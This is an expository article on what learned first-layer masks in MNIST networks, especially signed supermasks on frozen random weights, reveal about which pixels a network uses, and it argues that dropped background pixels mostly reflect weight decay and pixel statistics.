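# What learned first-layer masks show about the pixels an image network uses

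## Pixels, first-layer weights and what it means to use a pixel

A neural network that classifies images takes in a list of pixel brightnesses, passes them through layers of simple computing units, and outputs a score for each possible label. The first-layer connections link the pixels to the units in the first layer. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one pixel affects one unit. A first-layer mask is a set of learned switches on these connections. When a switch is zero, the pixel's value no longer reaches that unit.

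Researchers have learned such masks to shrink networks and to find out whether random weights can be useful. On handwritten digits, the masks tend to cut off the empty margins and keep the area where the ink falls. Koster, Grothe and Rettinger (2022) concluded from one of their masks in *Signing the Supermask* that the first layer "acts as a filter and feature selector". If they are right, a mask is an easy way to find out which parts of an image a network relies on. Whether they are right depends on what "using a pixel" means and on some simple facts about the images.

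### From a picture to 784 numbers

Most of the experiments use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe starting from black-and-white scans of digits written by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. They scaled each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box, which turned hard edges into greys, and placed it in a 28-by-28 image with its centre of mass in the middle. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each labelled from 0 to 9. Every pixel is an integer from 0 to 255, where 255 is full ink.

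A fully connected network, in which every unit of a layer has a connection to every input, takes a single vector. The software therefore first flattens the image by laying its rows end to end, which gives 28 × 28 = 784 numbers. With rows and columns numbered from 0, the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$ lands at position $i = 28r + c$. Pixels next to each other in a row stay adjacent, but vertical neighbours end up 28 places apart. For example, the pixel in row 14, column 14 becomes number 406, and the one directly below it becomes number 434.

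Stacking all the flattened training images gives a table of 60,000 rows and 784 columns. Each row is one digit. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that each column holds the intensity at one pixel location, which statisticians call a feature. "Feature selection" here means keeping some columns and discarding others.

Fashion-MNIST has the same format and number of images as MNIST, but shows ten categories of clothing from the retailer Zalando. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) describes it as somewhat harder to classify than MNIST, and notes that MNIST has significantly more pixels that never change across the training images, or change in only a few of them.

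### The first layer

Write $x_i$ for the brightness at position $i$. Unit $j$ of the first layer computes

$$h_j = \phi\Big(b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{784} W_{ji}\,x_i\Big)$$

where $W_{ji}$ is the weight from pixel $i$ to unit $j$, $b_j$ is a constant called the bias, and $\phi$ is a fixed function, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. (The sum numbers the pixels from 1, the usual habit in formulas.) The units of this layer are "hidden" because they sit between the input and the output.

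Each weight belongs to one position in the image. $W_{ji}$ multiplies the brightness at position $i$, whether that pixel is part of the bar of a 7 or the loop of an 8. One can therefore arrange the 784 weights of a single hidden unit in a 28 by 28 square and view them as a picture, as in scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*. Because the weights are tied to fixed positions, the centring of the digits also matters a great deal. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the lost procedure behind MNIST and found a rounding error that leaves the average digit's centre of mass half a pixel from the centre of the image. Training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test set.

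The standard small network for this work is LeNet-300-100, which has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and 10 outputs, one per digit. It has 784 × 300 = 235,200 weights in the first layer, 300 × 100 = 30,000 in the second and 100 × 10 = 1,000 in the last, for a total of 266,200. Including the 410 biases, it has 266,610 parameters. The first layer holds 88% of the weights, so removing weights from this network mostly means removing connections from pixels. LeCun and colleagues (1998) list a test error of 3.05% for a network with these hidden layers. Han, Tran and colleagues started from a version with an error of 1.64% in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015).

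### Connection masks, pixel gates and pixel maps

A connection mask has one switch for every pair of pixel and hidden unit. It changes the formula to

$$h_j = \phi\Big(b_j + \sum_i M_{ji}\,W_{ji}\,x_i\Big), \qquad M_{ji} \in \{0, 1\}$$

so that $M_{ji} = 0$ removes the connection and $M_{ji} = 1$ leaves it alone. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, write the whole masked network compactly as $f(x; w \odot m)$, where $\odot$ means multiplying two arrays entry by entry. Koster and colleagues also allow the value −1, which keeps a connection but flips the sign of its weight. In LeNet-300-100 the first-layer connection mask has 235,200 entries.

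A pixel gate is a single switch or multiplier $g_i$ on the pixel itself:

$$h_j = \phi\Big(b_j + \sum_i W_{ji}\,g_i\,x_i\Big)$$

There are only 784 pixel gates, one per pixel. Setting $g_i = 0$ removes pixel $i$ from the input to all 300 units, whereas a connection mask can remove a pixel's connection to one unit and keep its connection to another. An on-off pixel gate is equivalent to a connection mask in which all 300 entries for a pixel are the same.

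To turn a connection mask into something one can look at, researchers count how many connections each pixel has left, $c_i = \sum_j |M_{ji}|$, and arrange the counts in the shape of the image. That picture is the pixel map. Take an image of 3 by 3 pixels, numbered 1 to 9 in reading order, and a first layer of four hidden units with this mask:

| Hidden unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
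| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Connections left | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Folding the bottom line back into three rows of three gives the pixel map:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 |

The four corners have no connections left, and the remaining pixels form a cross. The map no longer shows which units each pixel feeds, or the sizes and signs of the surviving weights. Pixel 8 scores higher than pixel 2, but pixel 2 could affect the output far more if its two weights are large.

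Papers often print the mask unfolded, as a long strip with one column per pixel. Han and colleagues removed the small weights from a trained LeNet-300-100 and found that the first layer's surviving connections formed 28 bands, each 28 pixels wide. The small example has the same structure. Its counts are 0 2 0, 2 3 2, 0 3 0, which form three humps, one for each row of the image. In MNIST the connections survive mainly in the middle columns, so each row appears in the strip as a dense stretch with a gap on either side. The bands thin out towards the two ends of the strip because those ends are the top and bottom of the image.

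The stripes come from the order in which the image's pixels are flattened. Shuffling the 784 positions in the same way in every image before training would remove the stripes until the shuffle was undone, but a fully connected network would learn just as well, since its design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. In a figure by Koster and colleagues, the stripes of a flattened "8" line up with those of the flattened mask below it, as they would for almost any digit and any mask that are both densest in the middle.

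### How bright and how blank MNIST is

The pixels of the 60,000 training images have a mean of 0.1307 and a standard deviation of 0.3081 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the code and output in *MNIST mean and std*, a thread on a course forum. These are about 33 and 79 on the original scale of 0 to 255. The standard deviation is more than twice the mean because, as *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* (2026) notes, most pixels are zero. Many training programs subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation before the network receives the image. Background then becomes −0.42 and full ink becomes 2.82, so a pixel that is always background has a constant nonzero value.

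The number of blank pixels, positions that show background in every training image, is usually given as 67. The machine-learning package H2O can be used to check this because it ignores constant columns by default, as its documentation page *ignore_const_cols* explains. In the H2O notebook *deeplearning mnist introduction*, the training set has 784 pixel columns and the resulting network has 717 input neurons, a difference of 67.

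The number of positions that are always zero depends on which images are included, and adding images can never raise it. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports 65 such positions over all 70,000 training and test images. That is two fewer than in the training images alone, so two positions that are blank throughout training are nonzero in at least one test image. A blog post, *Kaggle Digit Recognizer* (2013), reports 76 in a file of 42,000 digits and 109 in a sample of 1,000.

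Only 67 positions, under 9% of the image, are blank throughout the training data, because LeCun and colleagues centred the digits by mass. A 7 has much of its ink near the top, so centring it this way pushes its foot down into the margin. If every digit sat in a 20 by 20 box in the exact middle of the field, 384 border positions would be blank. Between the blank corners and the busy middle is a broad zone where ink appears occasionally. The count provides a simple check on any pixel map, since a mask that completely cuts off more than 67 positions has cut off some that vary in the training data.

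### Four senses of "use"

The claim that a network uses a pixel can mean any of four things, and a pixel map directly measures only one of them.

Saying that a network uses a pixel may mean that, after masking, at least one first-layer weight from that pixel is not zero. This is a weak claim about the network's wiring, because the surviving weight may be tiny, or the hidden unit it feeds may have lost all its own connections to the next layer.

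A trained network is sensitive to a pixel if changing that pixel alone changes the network's output. Sensitivity requires a live connection, but it also depends on the starting image and the pixel's new value, which may never occur at that position in real data.

A pixel is necessary if a network retrained without it performs worse. The retrained network can use other pixels to compensate, so necessity depends on the data and the training method, and little on the original network's weights.

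A set of pixels is sufficient if a network given only those pixels performs about as well as one given all of them. Many different sets can be sufficient.

The four differ even in a toy case where each image has three pixels, P, Q and R, each either 0 or 1. P and Q always have the same value, R is always 0, and the label is "yes" exactly when P and Q are 1. A trained network computes the score $2x_P + 0x_Q + 1.5x_R - 1$ and answers "yes" when the score is above zero. It classifies every image correctly. The weight of 1.5 on R is left over from the random starting weights.

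| Pixel | Live connection | Sensitivity | Necessity | Sufficient alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Q | no | no | no | yes |
| R | yes | yes | no | no |

Q predicts the label perfectly, but it has no connection, so a pixel map would show it as dropped. R has a connection, and switching it on in a "no" image flips the answer to "yes", even though R carries no information about anything. The network's accuracy comes entirely from P, but P is not necessary, because a network retrained without it could put the weight on Q. A retrained network would lose accuracy only if both P and Q were removed.

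The data also doesn't determine how the weight is divided between P and Q, because any two weights that add up to 2 give the same score on every real image. A penalty on the squares of the weights is smallest when each weight is 1, which would leave both pixels connected. A penalty on the number of connections is smallest when one pixel has the full weight of 2 and the other has 0. This penalty is the same whichever pixel has the weight, so two training runs could produce opposite masks and identical predictions on real images.

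The example used exact twins for convenience, but neighbouring pixels in MNIST are nearly twins. *Quantifying and testing dependence to categorical variables* (2025) selected 96 of the 784 pixels by a statistical measure of how strongly they jointly determine the label. XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees, reached an accuracy of 0.979 on those 96 and 0.980 on all 784. At least for this classifier, the 96 are sufficient or nearly so, and the other 688 are unnecessary as a group. Many of those 688 still lie where digits have ink and would help to predict the label if the selected pixels were missing.

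Saying that one classifier does "about as well" as another also requires a margin of error. By the formula Yadav and Bottou use, an error rate near 2% on 10,000 test images has a 95% margin of roughly 0.3 percentage points either way, so a gap of 0.1 points is well within the margin. Comparing two classifiers image by image can detect much smaller differences. If one makes all the mistakes of the other and four more, that is enough to call it worse.

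## A mask on frozen random weights that drops the background

Koster and colleagues got their mask by giving LeNet-300-100 random weights and freezing the sizes of those weights. They used the training images only to choose which connections to keep, cut or reverse. During training, many pixels near the edge of the image lost all their connections. The method came from a puzzle about pruning, which removes connections by setting their weights to zero.

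### The first supermasks

In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large network with random starting weights contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task just as well by itself. To find one, they trained the whole network, cut the connections whose weights ended up smallest, put the surviving weights back to their starting values, and trained again. Zhou and colleagues, who wanted to know why this works, noticed that the cut-down networks classified digits well above chance even before retraining. Random weights with the right connections removed got nearly 40% of digits right, compared with about 10% for guessing. They called a mask that makes untrained weights perform this far above chance a supermask.

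They propose that masking partly trains the network. Weights that end up small have often shrunk during training, so setting them to zero at the start moves them in the direction training would have. As a test, they froze the cut weights at their random starting values instead of at zero, and the networks generally did worse. Then they zeroed only the cut weights that had shrunk during training and froze the other cut weights at their starting values. These networks matched the originals at low pruning rates and beat them at high ones.

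Masks of this kind still need a trained network to copy from. Zhou and colleagues went on to learn masks directly, with every weight frozen at its random value. Each connection gets a score, which a sigmoid function converts into a probability. Each time images pass through the network, the connection is turned on with that probability and is otherwise off (a Bernoulli sample). Training adjusts the scores, and Zhou and colleagues average test accuracy over 10 sampled masks.

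Two adjustments helped. One was to replace each random weight with a signed constant, a number of fixed size for the whole layer that keeps only the weight's plus or minus sign. The other was to rescale the weights as connections disappear. If only a quarter of a layer's connections are on, the surviving weights are multiplied by four, which keeps the total input to the next layer at a similar level. The MNIST results, each for whichever pruning rate worked best, were as follows:

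| Mask | Random weights | Signed constants |
|---|---|---|
| Best mask copied from a trained network | 79.3% | 86.3% |
| Learned mask | 95.3% | 96.4% |
| Learned mask with rescaling | 97.8% | 98.0% |

Training the same network's weights in the ordinary way gave 97.7%. The learned masks cut from 7% to 89% of the weights, depending on the starting scores.

The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference, which has published the reviews (NeurIPS, 2019). One review called the work a well-executed empirical analysis but regretted the lack of harder datasets. Two reviewers also asked for more analysis of the masks themselves. In their reply, also published there, Zhou and colleagues agreed that such analysis would be a valuable direction for research.

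Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, stopped choosing connections by coin flip. They argued that random sampling almost never produces the same subnetwork twice in a large network, which makes the training signal unstable. Their algorithm, edge-popup, keeps the highest-scoring connections in each layer, up to a fixed percentage. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it found a subnetwork of 20.6 million untrained weights with an accuracy of 73.3%, the same as a conventionally trained network with 21.8 million. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) reported that, on small colour photographs, a method based on Zhou and colleagues' sampling failed to find competitive supermasks once more than half the weights were removed, while a deterministic method still reached 75% accuracy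 with a quarter of the weights or fewer.

Random weights can do this because there are so many subsets to choose from. Ramanujan and colleagues suppose that any given subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of being good. The chance that all $S$ subnetworks are bad is then roughly $(1-q)^S$, which goes to zero as the network gets wider because $S$ grows so fast. Mathematicians have since made the argument precise. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) cites a proof that pruning alone can turn a random network into a close approximation of any target network of width $n$ and depth $l$, if the random network is twice as deep and wider by a factor on the order of $\log(nl)$.

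### Keep, cut or flip

Koster and colleagues changed the supermask by allowing a mask entry to be −1 as well as 0 or 1, and by replacing the coin flips with fixed thresholds.

Every connection from pixel $i$ to hidden unit $j$ starts with a frozen weight $W_{ji}$, which is $+c$ or $-c$ with equal probability. The constant $c$ is the same throughout the layer. The connection also has a score $S_{ji}$, an ordinary real number that starts at a small random value around zero. Two thresholds, $\tau_n$ below zero and $\tau_p$ above it, convert the score into a mask entry:

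$$M_{ji} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_{ji} \ge \tau_p \\ 0 & \text{if } \tau_n < S_{ji} < \tau_p \\ -1 & \text{if } S_{ji} \le \tau_n \end{cases}$$

The input to unit $j$ is then $a_j = \sum_i M_{ji} W_{ji} x_i$. Because the thresholds are fixed, training determines how many connections remain, whereas edge-popup sets that number in advance. In the digit network, only 6.3% of the mask entries are zero at the start, so nearly every pixel begins with most of its 300 connections. Training removes most of the connections it will remove early on, and the number remaining then levels off.

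Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, needs a workaround to learn the scores. It calculates how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are, and moves the number in the direction that lowers the loss. Because of the thresholds, a small change in a score usually leaves the mask entry unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the score would never move.

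The straight-through estimator gets around this by using the real thresholds to compute the network's output but pretending, when it calculates the gradient, that the mask entry is equal to the score. The estimated gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial S_{ji}} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}\, W_{ji}\, x_i$$

where $L$ is the loss. Take a connection with a weight of 0.08 and a score of 0.012, and put the thresholds at −0.01 and 0.01, the values that Koster and colleagues recommend for their convolutional networks. The connection is on. Suppose that the pixel's value is 1.5 and that the loss rises at a rate of 0.5 as the unit's input grows. The estimate is 0.5 × 0.08 × 1.5 = 0.06. With a learning rate of 0.05, the score falls by 0.003 to 0.009, which is between the thresholds, and the connection switches off. The estimator keeps updating the score even while the connection is off.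 After seven more steps like this one the score is −0.012, and the connection comes back with its sign reversed.

This only approximates the true gradient. Ramanujan and colleagues proved that when their version of the rule swaps one connection for another, the loss on the current batch of images goes down, as long as the loss is smooth enough. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) warns that the estimator can bias the search and slow it down. Because the search is approximate, a better mask might leave out some of the connections it keeps.

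Because the mask can flip any sign, each connection can end up at $-c$, 0 or $+c$ whatever its random starting sign was. So although the weights are called "frozen" and "random", Koster and colleagues are in effect training a network whose weights can take three values, which they describe as a convenient side effect.

A signed mask is easier to interpret as a statement about pixels than a binary mask. A zero in a binary mask is ambiguous, because the pixel may be of no use to the unit, or the connection may have drawn the wrong sign, which a binary mask can only correct by cutting the connection. A signed mask can flip the sign instead. The constants also remove a weakness of pixel maps, which ignore the sizes of the surviving weights. Here all the surviving first-layer weights have the same size, so counting a pixel's connections also measures their total strength.

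### Accuracy with 4% of the weights

Koster and colleagues trained the digit network 50 times, with new random weights and scores each time. The masks kept an average of 3.77% of the weights, or about 10,000 of 266,200. The average test accuracy was 97.48%, and the middle 90% of runs fell between 97.3% and 97.7%. Conventionally trained networks of the same shape averaged between 97.40% and 97.43%. These differences are too small to matter on a test set of 10,000 images, so the masked networks are as accurate as the full ones.

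Zhou and colleagues' best result, 98.0%, is half a point higher, but they do not give an exact pruning rate for it. The size of the constant also makes some difference. When Koster and colleagues tried two standard choices instead of their own, they got 97.12% with 4.93% of the weights left and 96.89% with 5.51% left.

The number of surviving connections also depends on the training settings. When Koster and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.01, only about 1.4% of the weights survived, the first layer lost even more of its connections, and accuracy fell. The number of dropped pixels would therefore probably change with the learning rate too. Koster and colleagues leave the reason for the lower rate's effect to future work.

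### Fifty masks added together

Koster and colleagues first support the claim that the first layer selects features with a picture of a flattened "8" above one randomly chosen mask. They write that inputs corresponding to a background pixel are "completely masked", while those that receive "actual information" get through. But almost any other digit would have lined up with the mask too.

The appendix has much better evidence. Koster and colleagues took the first-layer masks from all 50 runs, replaced each −1 with 1, and added them up, so an entry of 0 in the sum means the connection was off in every run. They also added up 50 binary masks trained with the same settings. Both kinds of mask cut 97.2% of the first-layer connections on average, which leaves about 6,600 of 235,200, or 8.4 per pixel.

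The sums can be compared with those expected from 50 masks that don't depend on the pixels. If each connection were off with probability 0.972, independently of all other connections and runs, a given connection would be off in all 50 runs with probability $0.972^{50}$, about 24%. Each pixel has 300 connections, so for a pixel to be cut off in all 50 runs, 300 × 50 = 15,000 switches would all have to be off, which has probability about $10^{-185}$. Even in a single run, the expected number of pixels with no connections would be only 0.16.

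| | Signed masks | Binary masks | Independent random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections off, average per run | 97.2% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Connections off in all 50 runs | 54.11% | 43.63% | about 24% |
| Pixels cut off in all 50 runs | 284 | 144 | 0 |
| Pixels with at most 100 survivors in 50 runs | 364 | 260 | 0 |

The last row uses a looser criterion that allows each pixel up to 100 surviving connections over the 50 runs, or an average of two per run. Random masks would leave each pixel with about 420.

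So the masks depend on the pixels. The agreement between runs must also come from the pixels rather than the hidden units, because each run starts from fresh random numbers and unit 12 in one run has nothing in common with unit 12 in the next. If a particular connection is off in more runs than chance would produce, the reason must be the pixel it comes from.

The pixels that are always cut off explain only part of the excess over chance. These 284 pixels account for 36% of all first-layer connections. Of the connections from the other 500 pixels, about 28% are off in every run, compared with about 11% if the surviving connections were spread evenly over those pixels. The masks therefore also keep more connections from some of the 500 pixels than from others, as expected if connections thin out gradually towards the edge.

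This kind of baseline is easy to beat, however. It rules out masks that treat all pixels alike, but any rule that treats them differently would pass, even a crude one such as "cut the pixels that rarely have ink". *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) uses the same kind of baseline for random networks trained on MNIST in two ways, by learning a mask on the hidden units and by learning the units' biases. It models chance as two independent coin flips whose probabilities match the share of active units in each network. Koster and colleagues give no chance level for their masks, although they say that very sparse layers will look alike by chance. At a pruning rate of 97.2%, two unrelated masks would agree on about 94.5% of their entries.

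### More than the blank pixels

Only 67 pixels are blank in every training image, so at least 217 of the 284 pixels that the signed masks cut off in every run have ink in some training image. The same is true of at least 77 of the pixels that the binary masks cut off in every run.

The blog post *Kaggle Digit Recognizer* counted 109 blank positions in a sample of 1,000 digits, so at least 175 of the 284 dropped positions have ink somewhere in those 1,000 images. The 217 are therefore not all rare cases with ink in only one image out of 60,000. The masks are removing pixels that occasionally have ink, and the networks classify as well as before.

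This does establish something about sufficiency. In every run, the finished network got its input from at most the other 500 pixels, and it performed as well as a network with all 784. Those 500 are enough. It also shows that the finished networks are almost completely insensitive to the 284. ("Almost" because Koster and colleagues standardise each image by its own mean and standard deviation. Extra ink on a masked pixel changes both numbers, and so very slightly changes the value of every other pixel.)

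But many of the 500 pixels that the masks keep could probably be removed too. A digit in MNIST fits in a 20 by 20 box, so it covers at most 400 pixels, and at least 100 of the 500 are background in any given image. The classifier XGBoost did about as well on 96 chosen pixels as on all 784.

Dropping pixels also accounts for only part of what the masks do. An average mask has about 228,600 zeros in the first layer, of which 85,200, or 37%, are on the 284 dropped pixels. The rest are on pixels that keep a connection in at least one run. Because the weights are frozen, all the learning has to happen through the mask. Much of it consists of removing connections that don't fit, so that each hidden unit responds to a useful pattern. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) shows this happening in a very small network. Removing 75% of the untrained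 first-layer weights, with a mask taken from the trained network, produced many new "codes", the paper's term for the weight patterns a network uses to compute features. Training the remaining weights added more codes and raised accuracy from 0.856 to 0.963.

The mask matters much less when the weights can be trained. *Double-Scoring* (2026) compares masks before and after the surviving weights are trained. Random masks, which take no account of the data, perform poorly on frozen weights, but after training they can reach accuracies comparable to those of other sparse networks. The selective pattern that Koster and colleagues found is therefore a product of their training procedure, and a sparse network doesn't necessarily need it.

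### What Koster and colleagues concluded

Koster and colleagues conclude from the 50 masks that signed supermasks are more consistent than binary ones and have "more understanding of the given data", because they concentrate on specific inputs and mostly disregard the background. The signed masks are indeed more consistent. They cut off almost twice as many pixels by the strict criterion, though Koster and colleagues suspect that the factor of two is a coincidence. The ratio falls to 1.4 under the looser criterion, so some of the difference is due to a few stray connections that binary masks leave on pixels they have otherwise cut off.

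A procedure can be perfectly consistent without "understanding" anything about digits. For example, it could switch off every connection whose pixel rarely changes. Training might work in much this way, since the pixel's value is a factor in the update for each score.

The accuracy figures do not settle it either. The binary networks averaged 97.03%, almost half a point below the signed ones, but better pixel selection may have contributed nothing to that gap, because the two also differ in their later layers. The signed networks keep about 11% of the weights there and the binary ones about 13%, and a binary mask cannot correct a wrong sign in any layer.

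Koster and colleagues also remark that normal neural networks could never have so many weights that are zero in every run, but this is only because ordinary training almost never sets a weight to exactly zero. The fair comparison is with a network trained normally and then pruned. Han and colleagues had already found a similar banded pattern in such a network in 2015.

Koster and colleagues did not run several experiments that would help test the claim and would take little compute on MNIST. They did not blank out the kept pixels to see which ones the networks depend on, or retrain a network without them. They also did not compare the learned masks with masks of the same density based only on the amount of ink at each position.

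Koster and colleagues also looked at masks in deeper layers, but were much more cautious about them. For each of four convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, they printed two masks from the first fully connected layer after the filters. The two masks in each pair look very similar, with grids in one network and wide empty bands in another. Yet they call it "very difficult" to interpret these masks as they had the digit mask, because these layers are hidden and depend on the layers before and after them. A first-layer mask is easier to read because each of its columns corresponds to a known place in the image. This also makes it easy to see a digit-shaped pattern and assume that the network must have recognised something about digits.

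Later work has mostly used the method without studying the pixels. *Masked Random Noise for Communication Efficient Federated Learning* (2024) builds on masked random weights to reduce the data that devices exchange when they train a model together. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) looks for signed masks that work with any random starting weights. It compares its method with a rival to that of Koster and colleagues, because the rival had been tested on larger and more varied networks. No one appears to have published a replication of the pixel counts by late 2026.

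The interpretation of the first layer also rests on MNIST alone. The other networks in the paper are convolutional, so their first-layer weights are not tied to fixed pixel positions and cannot give a pixel map. Fashion-MNIST would be the natural second dataset, since the same network could run on it unchanged. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* notes that Fashion-MNIST's clothing images have far fewer pixels that rarely or never vary between images. If the masks cut off pixels because they rarely vary, the same training on Fashion-MNIST should leave far fewer than 284 pixels without a connection.

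## Why connections from blank pixels disappear

How much training adjusts a connection's score depends on the pixel's value. If that value is zero in every image, the images don't affect the score, so something else must determine whether the connection survives.

### The learning signal at one connection

As in the straight-through update, the learning signal for one mask entry is the product of the weight, the pixel's value and the error signal $\delta_j$, the rate at which the loss rises as the unit's input grows:

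$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial M_{ji}} = W_{ji}\, x_i\, \delta_j$$

The weight $W_{ji}$ is random, and $\delta_j$ is the same for all 784 connections into the unit, so within a single image the signals from different pixels differ systematically only in the pixel value $x_i$.

Training averages this product over a batch of images. If $x_i$ is zero in all of them, the average is exactly zero, regardless of the labels or the network's error. The mask entry also has no effect on the outputs for those images, because it multiplies a zero. Two masks that differ only in entries for pixels that are zero throughout the dataset give the same predictions on every image in it.

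Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proved a similar result for ordinary trained weights in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). They call MNIST's blank positions "dead pixels". If a pixel is always zero, the best value for its weight is the one that minimises the regulariser, a penalty added to the training loss, typically to keep weights small. That value is usually zero. Without a regulariser, the weight stays at its random starting value.

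They also showed what happens when such weights stay random. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many sets of weights, drawn according to how well they fit both the data and a prior assumption about likely weights. The data have no influence on a dead pixel's weights, so these are drawn from the prior alone. A fully connected Bayesian network classified 98.2% of clean digits correctly, against 98.5% for a conventionally trained one. Adding random noise to every pixel lowered these figures to 43.2% and 70.6%. Noise confined to directions in which the training images hardly vary also reduced the Bayesian network's accuracy, but barely affected the conventional network's.

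The same reasoning applies to masks. Suppose that the background is coded as zero, and consider the 300 connections from one blank pixel:

- With the starting scores that Koster and colleagues used and no regulariser, about 280 of the connections would begin switched on and stay on. The margins would be the best-connected part of the pixel map.
- With weight decay, a regulariser that pulls every score towards zero, all 300 would eventually fall between the two thresholds and switch off.
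- With weight decay and the random sampling that Zhou and colleagues used, a score of zero means a probability of one half, so about 150 would be on in any one sample.

The network would be equally accurate on MNIST in all three cases. For a pixel that is always zero, the pixel map shows how the training procedure treats a connection that receives no signal.

### How long weight decay takes

Koster and colleagues trained their scores with weight decay. They don't report how fast this shrinks the scores, so the figures below are rough estimates calculated from their published settings.

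The learning rate was 0.05, the weight decay was 0.0005 and the momentum was 0.9. Momentum carries 90% of each update over into the next, which makes a steady pull ten times as strong in the long run. A score with no other signal therefore shrinks at each step by a fraction of about

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.0005}{1 - 0.9} = 0.00025$$

The number of steps depends on the batch size, which Koster and colleagues do not give. With batches of 100, each pass through the 60,000 training images takes 600 steps, and the score falls by about 14% per pass.

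Scores in the first layer start between −0.074 and 0.074, the range set by the standard initialisation Koster and colleagues chose. If all layers have the same thresholds, the reported 6.3% share of zeros at the start implies that these are near ±0.005. The largest scores would then have to shrink by a factor of 15 to reach them. Training ran for 100 passes, and the learning rate fell by 4% every ten passes.

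| Assumed batch size | Passes until a typical score switches off | Passes until the largest score switches off |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 6 |
| 100 | 14 | 18 |
| 128 | 17 | 24 |
| 256 | 36 | 50 |

Some software defines the penalty in a way that doubles its strength, which would roughly halve these times. Either way, weight decay alone would remove every connection from an always-zero pixel before training ended, unless the batches were larger than about 450 images.

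The early drop in surviving weights that Koster and colleagues saw supports this estimate only weakly, because connections from the 67 blank pixels make up at most 20,100 of the roughly 228,600 first-layer connections that an average mask removes.

### When the background is not zero

The estimate also assumes that a blank pixel's value is zero. In these experiments it was typically about −0.42, because Koster and colleagues standardised the images.

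A live connection from a blank pixel now affects the network on every image, much as a bias would. For example, a weight of 0.08 adds about −0.034 to the unit's input. The network had no bias terms, since the formula for its layers does not include them and the parameter count of 266,200 covers only the weights. Blank pixels were therefore one of the few ways for a hidden unit to get a nearly constant offset.

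To see how this changes training, split the batch average into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} x_i^{(n)} \delta_j^{(n)} = \bar{x}_i\,\bar{\delta}_j + \mathrm{Cov}(x_i, \delta_j)$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $n$ labels them, and the bars denote averages over the batch. The first part depends on the pixel's average value. The second is the covariance, which measures whether the pixel tends to be brighter on images where the error signal is higher.

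For a pixel that is always zero, both parts are zero. For a pixel that is always −0.42, the covariance is still zero, but the first part is $-0.42\,\bar{\delta}_j$. This is the same for all 67 blank pixels, so training pushes their connections together in the direction that corrects the unit's offset. Once the offset is correct, $\bar{\delta}_j$ is close to zero and weight decay shrinks the connections again.

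The 284 pixels that the signed masks cut off in every run probably include the blank ones. If so, the blank pixels were cut off even though they had an effect, probably because the units could get their offset from the pixels that stay connected, which also show background in many images. Training the same masks on images with a background of zero would help test this explanation.

In a network with biases, the value used to code the background affects even the final weights. Izmailov and colleagues give a more general result for pixels with any constant value $v$. A regulariser that penalises weights and biases equally makes such a pixel's weight equal to $v$ times the unit's bias. For the same pictures, the weight is therefore zero if the background is coded as 0, but −0.42 times the bias if it is coded as −0.42.

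Standardising images one by one also makes a blank pixel's value vary somewhat from image to image. If a share $p$ of the pixels in a pure black-and-white image is inked, the background value becomes $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which is −0.23 for 5% ink and −0.50 for 20%. Every blank pixel therefore indicates how much ink the image contains. Since a 1 usually takes less ink than a 0, even a pixel that is never inked helps a little to predict the label. But all the background pixels in an image have the same value, so no single one of them is necessary.

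### Pixels that rarely have ink

At least 217 of the 284 dropped pixels do have ink in some training image, and the same calculation suggests why they go too. To keep a connection on, the learning signal has to balance weight decay at the threshold, where the pull is 0.0005 × 0.005 = 0.0000025. Standardised ink is about 3.2 units above the background. If a pixel has ink in a small fraction $f$ of images, and the unit's average error signal on those images differs from the rest by $d$, the covariance is about $3.2fd$. With a weight of 0.08, the connection survives only if

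$$0.08 \times 3.2 \times f \times d \ge 0.0000025$$

or roughly $fd \ge 0.00001$. For a pixel with ink in one image out of ten, a lasting difference of 0.0001 is enough. For one image in a thousand, the difference has to be about 0.01, and for a single image out of 60,000 it has to be about 0.6. Error signals shrink as the network learns to classify the images correctly, so the rarest pixels are the hardest to keep.

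A stroke near the edge might be an excellent clue to the label, but if such strokes are rare enough, their signal is still too small to offset the decay. There is no sharp boundary between blank pixels and used ones, which fits the gradual thinning of connections towards the edge.

### SNIP applies the same product before training

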